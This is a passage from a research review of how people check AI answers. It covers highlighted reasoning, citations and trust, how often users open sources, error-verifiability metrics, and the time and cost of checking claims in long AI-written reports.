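The researchers selected 60 right and 60 wrong answers, half to school arithmetic problems and half to questions about a short text. They made a plain version of each answer by removing the tags, so the two versions had the same words.

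They randomly assigned 63 undergraduate and graduate students to see either highlighted answers or plain ones. Each student judged ten answers as correct or incorrect, with two minutes for each and no scratch paper or outside help. The table shows the averages, with the spread in brackets.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Accuracy on right answers | 78.82% (± 28.26) | 84.48% (± 20.28) |
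| Accuracy on wrong answers | 72.21% (± 21.99) | 54.83% (± 30.13) |

Highlights reduced the time people took by 24%. They also lowered the error detection rate by 17 percentage points, but the false rejection rate by only 6. Accuracy improved only on the right answers, though the paper lists better accuracy among its findings without that limit. From these figures, overall accuracy on an equal mix of right and wrong answers would be about 70% with highlights and 76% without.

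The large spread makes the benefit less certain than the harm. If the two groups were about the same size and the spread is the standard deviation between students, the true fall in error detection could plausibly be from 4 to 31 points, and the true effect on right answers could range from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 18.

The time limit may also have affected the comparison. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a mistake if it was right. The group with plain answers was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often. Suppose this happened in 10% of its verdicts and never in the other group's, and that these students would otherwise have been right 70% of the time. The rule would then have raised the plain group's accuracy on wrong answers by 3 points and lowered its accuracy on right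 answers by 7. Timeouts could therefore explain all of highlighting's apparent benefit on right answers, but only a small part of its harm on wrong ones.

### What the students missed

In the fog bank answer, the model started from the right numbers but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another problem, a music festival costs 420, a youth club pays a fifth of that, and the organiser already has 90. The model worked out the club's share but did not subtract it, so it gave the missing amount as 330 instead of 246. Students accepted both answers. The highlights confirmed that the model had copied the numbers correctly, but the errors were in the calculations.

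Highlights can also draw attention away from a fact the model overlooked. One passage described three field goals in the last quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two of them and answered "two". A reader who looks only at the highlights would find two field goals, matching the answer, and miss the third.

Colour does not always have this effect. Zhou and colleagues, including one of the *HoT* researchers, also used matching colours in maths solutions, and students located more errors with them. But nearly all the solutions were wrong and there was no time limit for each question, so the students had good reason to keep looking for an error after the colours matched.

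Even shading meant as a warning can make people more likely to accept an AI's answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with an AI's help. In one version, red shading marked the words the AI was least certain of. People agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time with the shading and 67.4% without it. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, and neither accuracy nor time changed significantly. Perhaps people assumed the unshaded words were reliable.

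### When highlights raise overall accuracy

Half of the answers in the *HoT* experiment were wrong, but AI answers are usually right more often than that. If *p* is the share of right answers, highlights change overall accuracy by

0.0566*p* − 0.1738(1 − *p*).

This is positive only when *p* is above about 75%. The table shows the expected mistakes per 1,000 answers if students kept the same detection and false rejection rates.

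| Right answers | Missed errors, plain | Missed errors, highlighted | False rejections, plain | False rejections, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 139 | 226 | 106 | 78 |
| 75% | 69 | 113 | 159 | 116 |
| 90% | 28 | 45 | 191 | 140 |
| 98% | 6 | 9 | 208 | 152 |

When 90% of the answers are right, highlights prevent about 51 false rejections and add about 17 missed errors. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 3.8% to 5.6%.

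Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false rejection usually leads to a second look, which is expensive if a specialist has to do it. With highlights, students would reject 195 answers instead of 263, and the first round of checking would take about four hours less. Leaving aside the time saved, highlights are worth using if a missed error is less than about three times as bad as a false rejection. This may be true of practice exercises that a class will discuss anyway, but not of drug doses, where one missed error can do more harm than hundreds of second looks.

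Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that highlights can create a false sense of reliability, but argue that real answers are mostly right. They applied the students' accuracy rates to 17 sets of test questions and estimated that highlights would raise overall accuracy by 3.33 points on average, but lower it by about 2 points on questions about the positions of objects, which the models often got wrong.

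Part of the estimated gain comes from the models, because the calculation includes how much tagging improved the models' accuracy. On one set of algebra questions, tagging raised a Gemini model's accuracy from 81% to 96%, and the estimate for people rose by 5.8 points. If the model had stayed at 81%, the estimate would have risen by only 1.4 points.

Gains in overall accuracy also mean little when most answers are right. Once the share of correct answers, *p*, exceeds about 78%, a person who accepts every answer without reading it would score higher than either group of students.

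The students' detection rates may not hold when errors are rare, because people miss a larger share of rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when targets fell from 50% of cases to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are affected too. A second checker may not solve the problem, because people who see the same low share of targets can make the same mistakes (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026). In practice, students would therefore probably miss more than 28 of 100 errors with plain answers and more than 45 with highlights. The gap between the two could also change.

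### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Highlights appear on right and wrong answers alike, so they don't help a reader tell the two apart. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied how well an AI's justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct, which they call error verifiability.

To measure it, the researchers have a rater judge the answer alone, then have the same rater or another one judge it with the justification. They divide the answers into four groups based on the first verdict and calculate the share of correct second verdicts in each group.

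| Answer | Verdict without justification | Share of correct verdicts with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | *a* |
| Wrong | Rejected | *b* |
| Right | Rejected | *c* |
| Right | Accepted | *d* |

The score, called balanced verifiability, is the average of the four shares:

*v* = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4.

A rater who accepts everything gets 0 for *a* and *b* and 1 for *c* and *d*, so the overall score is 0.5 no matter how often the model is right. A perfect score is 1. Errors that look convincing lower *a* and *b*, which lowers the score even if errors are rare.

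The human evidence comes from 19 students who judged whether answers to 40 competition-level maths problems were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the AI's reasoning. They judged 83.6% correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had passed a test on similar problems, so many could probably work out the answers themselves. The result may not apply to readers who need the reasoning because they can't solve the problems on their own.

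The researchers used three AI models as raters for everything else. The models agreed moderately well with the students (kappa of about 0.5), but they may respond differently to some kinds of text. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), elaborate records of how an AI had done its work led AI checkers to reject correct work, whereas the students with highlights missed more errors.

By this measure, better models do not necessarily give better justifications. A training stage that taught a small model called Tulu to write answers raters prefer raised its accuracy on school maths from 66% to 82%. But when raters had accepted a wrong answer without its justification, the share they rejected after reading the justification fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing made the errors harder to notice.

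Across seven models, the more accurate ones also tended to have lower scores, although Llama 4 Maverick got 90% of the competition problems right and had the highest score on them. This comparison is less reliable because a model that gets 98% of 200 questions right makes only about four errors, and these determine half its score. Those errors are also likely to be on the hardest questions, where any justification would be difficult to judge.

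### Which changes helped

The researchers then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more formal style and shorter text lowered the scores on school maths by up to 0.08 and had mixed effects elsewhere. Adding words of doubt to the answers a model was least sure of also did little to help. Hedging every answer or none usually gave the best results, because a model's confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

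Two methods worked, and both gave the reader new information. For maths, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same question, then rewrote the justification to point out doubtful steps. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models. In the best case, after reading the justification, raters rejected 61% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, up from 42%.

This method was unreliable for factual questions, where a model may repeat the same false claim in every attempt. For these questions, the researchers split the justification into atomic claims, had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one, and added a visible note after every claim it judged wrong or could not verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09, but for one model's answers to general knowledge questions, raters still accepted about half of the errors they had first accepted without a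 justification.

Each note is a second opinion placed next to the claim it concerns. The notes require a better model, and a developer who has one could also let it correct the answer. No people judged the rewritten justifications, so it is unknown whether readers would check the marked claims more closely or assume that every claim without a note is correct.

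## Does the presence of a citation make people check less?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output or cue instead of checking for oneself. A citation could be such a cue, since someone who sees a small number after a sentence may assume that a source supports it and read on. But a doubtful reader can use the same number to find an error quickly. In everyday use people are free to ignore citations, whereas Irons and colleagues dropped data from participants who skipped the evidence.

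So far, citations seem to raise trust slightly, and most people don't open them. More trust doesn't necessarily lead to more errors, because people may be right to trust cited answers more. In the most direct test, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had sources.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number, and hovering over it showed a web address. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for the answer's text, while others saw effectively random ones, taken from searches for earlier participants' questions.

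On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their trust in answers at an average of 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

Participants trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones, after adjustment for age, education and similar factors. This is puzzling, because the two looked the same until someone hovered over a citation number, and people did that for only about one answer in ten. When they inspected random citations, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55. That drop was too small, and affected too few answers, to explain the gap. The gap may mostly reflect chance differences between the people in each group.

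In the same analysis, random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citation. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract says that even random citations raised trust. The significance tests treat all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If 30% of the variation came from some people rating more generously than others, the margins of error would be almost twice as wide, and the effect of a single citation would no longer be significant.

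People who inspected a citation trusted the answer less than people who didn't. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or checking may have caused the doubt. Surprisingly, people who had inspected a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment. Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans nine answers from Google's AI search, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with links to sources, and another saw the same text without them. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects remained significant when compared with results from randomly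 reshuffled groups.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. They conclude that references build trust even when invalid. But they changed only one link per answer, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every link were bad.

One answer in the experiment was wrong without any tampering. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included higher spending and tax cuts, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, one of only three out of nine to show a significant effect when tested individually. Anyone who opened the article could have noticed the mistake from its title.

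Votes by ordinary users point in the same direction. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on a website where people asked a question, got answers from two unnamed AI systems, and chose the better one. The researchers modelled the probability *P* that a user prefers answer A to answer B as

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *βx*,

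where *s* is the strength of each system and *x* is the difference in the number of citations, on a normalised scale. They estimated *β* at 0.209. If two systems are equally strong and A is one unit ahead in citations, users would choose A about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, an AI model classified whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

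These are correlations, so the extra citations may not have caused the votes. Users also preferred longer answers, which have more room for citations. And someone may like an answer because its links lead to further reading, without believing every sentence in it.

### How often people open citations

How often people look at a citation depends on the setting and on what counts as looking.

| Study | What the researchers counted | How often |
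|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, online | Hovering over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Opening at least one of three sources | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, with a researcher observing | Opening sources | 63.8% |

The last two rows come from the same team. In the observed sessions, 16 people used ChatGPT and said aloud what they were thinking, which may have made them more careful. The online experiment, with 308 people, is probably closer to normal behaviour. In that experiment, 189 people never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had sources.

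When the AI's answer came without an explanation, online participants were about as likely to open a source if the answer was wrong (27.9%) as if it was right (28.2%), so they didn't seem to know which answers needed checking.

More citations may encourage people to check them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 58% of the people who saw five citations per answer inspected at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of these inspections may have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single number.

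People also seem to rarely open sources outside experiments. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on search analytics, cites a finding that people click less when a search page has an AI summary and rarely click the summary's sources. Earlier research cited in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that summaries and snippets can reduce clicks on search results even when they aren't written by AI.

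Time is one likely reason. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 for those who didn't. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines, and those with citations had nine on average. At a minute each, opening all nine would take much longer than reading most answers.

People may also lose interest as they go. Li and Aral's participants spent more time on answers with links than on those without, but mainly for the first three of the nine answers. Ding and colleagues saw no such decline over ten questions. Li and Aral counted all clicks on the page, including those on the rating questions, so we can't tell from their data how often people opened the links.

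People can also look at the evidence without checking the answer against it. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) watched five graduate students use a chatbot that answered questions about food and disease. Beside each answer were tables of the facts the system had retrieved from a database. The researchers had tampered with the system, for example by reversing "positively correlated" and "negatively correlated" in its instructions, and had warned the students that answers might contain errors.

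The students tended to start with the answer and search the tables for words that matched it. One was satisfied after confirming "a couple of strings of information". Another skipped the check when the answer was what they expected, and a third accepted answers that "looked generic enough". Matching words is a poor way to catch a reversed relationship, because the food, the chemical and the disease all appear in the table whether the chemical helps or harms. Five people are too few to show how common these habits are, but they do show how someone can consult the evidence and still miss its meaning.

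### Whether people accept more wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested directly whether sources lead people to accept more errors. Each participant answered eight questions, and the AI was wrong on half of them. When the AI gave sources, participants agreed less often with its wrong answers and more often with its right ones.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
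|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The first two values are negative because, on these hard questions, the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources.

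Citing sources moved agreement with right and wrong answers in opposite directions, and this difference was statistically significant. An explanation raised agreement with both, as one would expect from a cue that makes an answer more convincing. If citations worked only as such a cue, they would also have raised agreement with both.

The next table separates the cases in which people opened a source from those in which they didn't. It combines answers with and without explanations.

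| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

The middle row shows slightly more wrong answers rejected than the top row, although the difference could be due to chance. If unopened citations made people careless, it should show fewer. The comparison may also put citations at a disadvantage, because the middle row leaves out people who opened a source, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

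For the same reason, opening a source may not have caused all of the improvement in the bottom row. People who opened one still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links led to whole web pages, so people had to search them for the relevant fact. The researchers had found these pages by asking the search engine Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, so the pages may not have addressed the error directly.

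Sources did have one effect that resembles automation bias. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, people shown sources were more confident in their final answers than people who weren't (5.43 vs. 4.92 on a seven-point scale), although 68% of their answers were still wrong. They were also less likely to want to ask the AI a follow-up question (47% vs. 65%). People who kept a wrong answer may therefore have been less inclined to look further.

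Sources can make some people trust an answer more and lead others to reject it. In their comments, some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. Another 45 said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

The main limitation of Kim and colleagues' study is that all the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They note that bad links might make people rely more on wrong answers, but they didn't test this.

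### Evidence with the errors marked

Two experiments published in November 2026 also found that evidence can make people more critical of wrong claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses records of what visitors do on a website. For example, it might report that 31.3% of South African mobile users added an item to their cart but never went to the checkout. Hovering over the number opens a panel that shows how the chatbot calculated it. The chatbot selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% had added an item and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

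Each experiment had 90 participants in three groups, who rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, another also saw the computer code behind them, and the third saw the panels. All ten claims were correct in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Evidence | First experiment, correct claims | Second experiment, correct claims | Second experiment, wrong claims |
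|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel with steps | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The first experiment doesn't show whether people checked carefully or trusted blindly, because either would raise the ratings of correct claims. Ratings of wrong claims can separate the two, and in the second experiment the panels lowered those ratings by almost four points on a six-point range.

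However, much of this drop may have come from the colour-coding. In the second experiment, the tool marked each wrong claim in red, along with the part of the panel that contradicted it, so participants didn't have to find the errors themselves. The panel was also always open, so the experiments don't show how many people would have hovered over a claim to see the panel.

The group shown code gives a better idea of how evidence without red marks affects ratings. Its members rated wrong claims 1.6 points lower than people shown no evidence did, but on average they were undecided about those claims. Many probably couldn't understand the code, since 16 of the 30 were beginners or had never programmed. A readable panel without red marks might have worked better, but no group saw one.

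The red marks were also always correct. A real tool will sometimes miss an error and present the claim as verified, and people who are used to reliable marks might then accept it without checking. In the *HoT* experiment, highlights similarly made wrong answers seem correct.

### When citations help and when they mislead

The findings of the trust experiments and the acceptance experiments are compatible. Citations can make every answer a little more believable while helping people who open them reject some wrong answers. The overall effect depends on how many people open the citations and what they find.

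Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that people accept when they see no citations. With citations, let *u* be the share accepted by people who don't open them, *v* the share accepted by people who do, and *q* the share of answers for which people open one. The share of wrong answers accepted with citations is then

(1 − *q*)*u* + *qv*.

Citations increase overreliance if this is greater than *a*, which happens when

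(1 − *q*)(*u* − *a*) > *q*(*a* − *v*).

Citations reduce the acceptance of wrong answers overall if the benefit to people who look at them outweighs the harm from reassuring people who don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 80.5% of wrong answers when there were no citations. When there were citations, the 25% of people who looked at them accepted 63.0% of wrong answers, and the rest accepted 75.8%. Citations therefore cut overall acceptance to about 73%.

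Suppose *a* and *v* stay the same but unopened citations do reassure people. The next table shows how large this reassurance effect would have to be to cancel the benefit.

| Answers for which people open a citation | Extra wrong answers accepted by people who don't open one, at break-even |
|---|---|
| 25% | 5.8 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.9 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points |

If people almost never open citations, even a tiny gain in credibility would do more harm than good, so the small effects on trust that Li and Aral measured could matter. Nobody has measured *u* and *a* for ordinary search engine users, so it is unclear whether citations do more harm than good in everyday use. The true limits are probably lower than those in the table, because part of the difference between *a* and *v* comes from careful people being more likely to open a source.

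The benefit also depends on whether the source exposes the error. Lee and colleagues give the example of a database entry that pineapple contains ozone. The entry came from a sentence about pineapple that had been treated with ozone, so a reader who opens the source can see the error. If the source itself contained the error, opening it would make the false claim more convincing.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. One false claim in Law and colleagues' experiment was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844. A reader only has to compare two numbers to catch this. Another was that email accounted for 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, when the chatbot had calculated the figure for all ages. Without a red mark, a reader has to notice that the chatbot didn't filter by age.

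Finally, people check more when checking is their task. Law and colleagues asked their participants how accurate each claim was, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a refund or a train usually just wants an answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI to get something done. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only six examined checking and two doubt, so it is often unclear why an intervention worked.

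Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make checking easier, such as sources, work more reliably than general warnings. In one study they reviewed, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnoses. In another, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail was more promising. But the review's evidence that citations reduce reliance on wrong answers comes largely from Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

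A tool can also make checking part of the task. After watching the five students, Lee and colleagues changed their system to show a summary of the evidence first and reveal the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm they have reviewed it. In a later study, some food scientists inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that people eventually learn to bypass interruptions that contain no useful information.

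### How often citations fail in 2026

People who use current systems often lack the good sources that Kim and colleagues' participants had. As noted earlier, 23% to 61% of the leading commercial models' citations failed in Onweller and colleagues' 2026 tests, depending on the model, and 6% to 22% failed on another 2026 benchmark. The gap between the benchmarks shows how much the failure rate depends on the questions and on how strictly the judge defines support.

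When answers have many citations, even a modest failure rate leaves most answers with at least one failed citation. The table applies three of these rates to an answer with nine citations, the average in *Synthetic Sources?*, and assumes that each citation fails independently.

| Citations that fail | Average number of failures in nine | Chance that all nine hold up | Chance of finding a failure by opening two |
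|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 | 57% | 12% |
| 23% | 2.1 | 10% | 41% |
| 61% | 5.5 | less than 0.1% | 85% |

Opening two citations can therefore give a reader a rough idea of how careful a system is. But the reader learns little about the other seven claims, so anyone who needs a particular fact should open the citation for it.

A quick glance at the link usually won't be enough. Most of the links that Onweller and colleagues tested led to a page on the right topic, even when the page lacked the specific fact. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation to see its address as a check. That would expose a random link, but not a relevant page that gives a different number or no number.

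## Does claim-by-claim checking stay affordable as texts get longer?

Most experiments so far used short answers and summaries. But AI agents that run many web searches also write long research reports, which can each contain hundreds of claims. Links make each claim quicker to check, but the total time still grows with the number of claims. Checking every claim in a long report takes hours, so most readers have to choose which ones to check.

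### The time for a full check

For a report with *n* claims, the total checking time is roughly

*T* = *F* + *nt*,

where *t* is the average time per claim and *F* is a fixed cost, such as reading the report once. Links reduce *t*, but twice as many claims still take about twice as long. A more condensed report reduces *n*, although synthesised sentences take longer to check, as the Stanford experiment showed.

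In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people took 45.8 seconds per answer with the full PDF and 33.0 seconds with three retrieved paragraphs. At those speeds, and ignoring *F*, checking a report with 200 claims would take about 153 minutes with PDFs and 110 with paragraphs. The paragraphs save 43 minutes, but checking 278 claims with them would take about as long as checking 200 with PDFs.

Even a full check will probably miss at least one error. People with paragraphs caught about 81% of the wrong answers. If a reader has the same chance of catching each of the four errors, the probability of catching all four is 0.81⁴, or about 43%. People with paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the right answers, which here would be 31 claims. The reader would end up with about 35 rejected claims, three of them actually wrong. Rechecking each one against the full source, at 45.8 seconds per claim,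 would add 26 minutes.

These times come from short popular science articles, and each person checked only 15 answers. Someone checking 200 claims may tire, then slow down or miss more errors. They may also speed up if many claims share a source, as the annotators did in Krishna and colleagues' highlighting experiment. If it takes *a* seconds to get to know each of *m* sources, the formula becomes

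*T* = *F* + *ma* + *nt*.

As an invented example, say a reader spends 60 seconds on each source and 20 seconds on each claim. Checking 200 claims would take 87 minutes if they came from 20 sources and 267 minutes if they came from 200.

### Timings from harder texts

Other material takes much longer to check per claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles with a set of AI and search tools. Sessions lasted 24.3 minutes on average and produced six verdicts, or one every four minutes.

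*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to timing people as they audit long cited reports. Specialists, mostly PhD students, spent over 400 hours checking 944 claims from 20 AI-written research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. That total includes three later rounds in which they reviewed an AI's objections to their verdicts. The first round took about two thirds of the time in the main part of the dataset. If that share holds for the rest, the first check took about 17 minutes per claim.

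| Material | Time per claim | Time for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short articles, with retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Short articles, with the full PDF | 46 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| Data-driven articles | about 4 minutes | about 13.5 hours |
| Selected claims in research reports | about 17 minutes | about 56 hours |

The last row overstates the time for an average report, because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose claims that were important or likely to be wrong. Their specialists also had to judge whether the wider scientific literature supported a claim, not just whether the cited page did. In a pilot, some claims took hours each to check.

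The extra time did not make the specialists reliable. The researchers had hidden 143 test claims with known answers among the others and planted errors in 120 of them. In the first round, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). They caught 64 of the 120 errors if they got all 23 sound claims right, and 87 if they got none of those right, so their error detection rate was between 53% and 73%. At those rates, a person would catch all four errors in the 200-claim report between 8% and 28% of the time.

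The specialists worked on questions from their own fields and had to pass the hidden tests to receive full pay, so a lack of knowledge or motivation is an unlikely explanation. Tiredness may be part of the explanation, since annotators in the pilot concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as a session went on.

Bad citations add more time. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports from their citations. One report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the cited government page gave 3 November. Another claim was true, but the cited page had never existed. In a report with 200 claims, 20 to 40 would need a separate search. At four minutes each, these searches would add 80 to 160 minutes to the 110 minutes that a check with paragraphs would take.

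### Random samples

The simplest way to save time is to check a random sample. If a reader draws *s* claims from a report with *n* claims, *w* of them wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − C(*n* − *w*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* claims from *n*. For 50 of the 200 claims, this gives

1 − (150/200) × (149/199) × (148/198) × (147/197) ≈ 69%.

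The table adds the results for a reader who catches only 81% of the errors they look at.

| Claims checked | Time at 33 seconds each | Chance of finding an error, perfect detection | Chance of finding an error, 81% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 minutes | 42% | 35% |
| 50 | 28 minutes | 69% | 60% |
| 100 | 55 minutes | 94% | 88% |
| 200 | 110 minutes | 100% | over 99% |

Checking a quarter of the claims therefore has a fair chance of showing that the report contains errors. But a sample of 50 claims includes only one of the four errors on average, and all four less than 0.4% of the time.

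A sample with no errors is only mildly reassuring. If the report had ten wrong claims instead of four, even a perfect checker would find none of them in a sample of 50 about 5% of the time. Random samples are useful for deciding whether to accept a report or send it back, or for ranking several systems, as Krishna and colleagues did with half of the clauses, but not for checking a particular claim before acting on it.

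### Riskiest and most important claims first

Readers rarely choose which claims to check at random. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewed reviewers checked only selected citations because they considered other parts of a review more important. They had little guidance, as only one of the six conferences whose reviewer guidelines the team examined told reviewers to look up citations, and it didn't say how many.

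Huang and colleagues chose 40 claims from each report more systematically. They rated every claim's importance from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the report's main argument would collapse without it. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. Within each level, claims that an AI checker had rejected were more likely to be chosen.

Time matters as well as risk and importance. If *p* is the chance that a claim is wrong, *h* the harm an error would do and *t* the time needed to check it, a reader with limited time does best to start with the highest values of

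*ph* / *t*,

assuming they are equally good at catching each error. Take a drug dose with a 5% chance of being wrong, a harm of 100 on some scale and a checking time of four minutes. It scores 1.25. A company's founding year with a 20% chance of being wrong, a harm of 1 and a checking time of 30 seconds scores 0.4. The dose comes first, although it is less likely to be wrong and takes longer to check.

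The weak point is *p*, because Kim and colleagues' online experiment suggested that people are poor at guessing which claims are wrong. Importance is easier to judge, since readers know what they want to use the report for. Even so, over half of the participants in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' PaperTrail study named lack of time as an obstacle to using the evidence.

### Letting a machine check first

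An AI checker can estimate the risk by judging every claim before a person sees the report. Huang and colleagues built one called DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them, then generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. It searches again if the evidence is insufficient, then gives a verdict with reasons.

Using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, DeepFact-Eval correctly judged 83.4% of 621 test claims, roughly 40% of which lacked support. It missed about 22% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 12% of the supported ones, based on the published precision and recall. The 83.4% score may be slightly too high, because the specialists settled the final answers partly by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's own arguments.

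If the machine performed equally well on the 200-claim report, it would flag about 26 claims, three of them wrong, and a person could check these in about 14 minutes. A person who detects 81% of the errors they check would find at least one about 98% of the time, compared with about 36% for a random sample of the same size. They would find all four of the report's errors only about 16% of the time, since both the machine and the person can miss an error. A full human check would find all four 43% of the time but take almost eight times as long.

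This assumes that the machine's mistakes and the person's are independent. If the same claims fool both, the results will be worse.

Machine checks also cost money. At December 2025 prices, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced this to $0.21 per claim, or $42 in total. Grouping also lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3% and raised the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepted from about 22% to about 41%. Checking claims one at a time with GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 raised accuracy to 87.2%.

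The machine's list of claims can also be incomplete. According to *DEER* (2025), citation checkers typically examine only sentences with their own citation. But reports often cite a source once and then make further claims from it several sentences or even sections later. Readers may also care about claims that the tool didn't select. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, participants highlighted 161 claims, 73 of which they had to add themselves.

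Huang and colleagues also used machine checks to improve human verdicts. After judging the claims on their own, the specialists saw an AI checker's verdicts and reasons, knowing that either side could be wrong. The results of this second round on the hidden test claims were as follows.

| First human verdict | AI verdict | Claims | Final human verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
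| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, though the work took about a third longer. Two further rounds with stronger checkers raised accuracy to 90.9%. By contrast, the crowdworkers in Si and colleagues' experiment followed ChatGPT's wrong explanations about two thirds of the time. The specialists knew their fields and had already reached a verdict, which may have helped them resist bad corrections. But no comparison group took a second look without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

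This procedure makes a full check more accurate but doesn't shorten it. People save time only if they skip the claims that the machine accepts, and then nobody catches any errors it missed.

### Using the AI's stated confidence

An AI can also state how sure it is of each item, so that people check only the doubtful ones. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, estimated how much work this saves in financial services. Four AI models did six kinds of task, including extracting terms from fund documents, reconciling accounts and summarising filings. They did each task in three ways:

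- The plain version only produced the answer.
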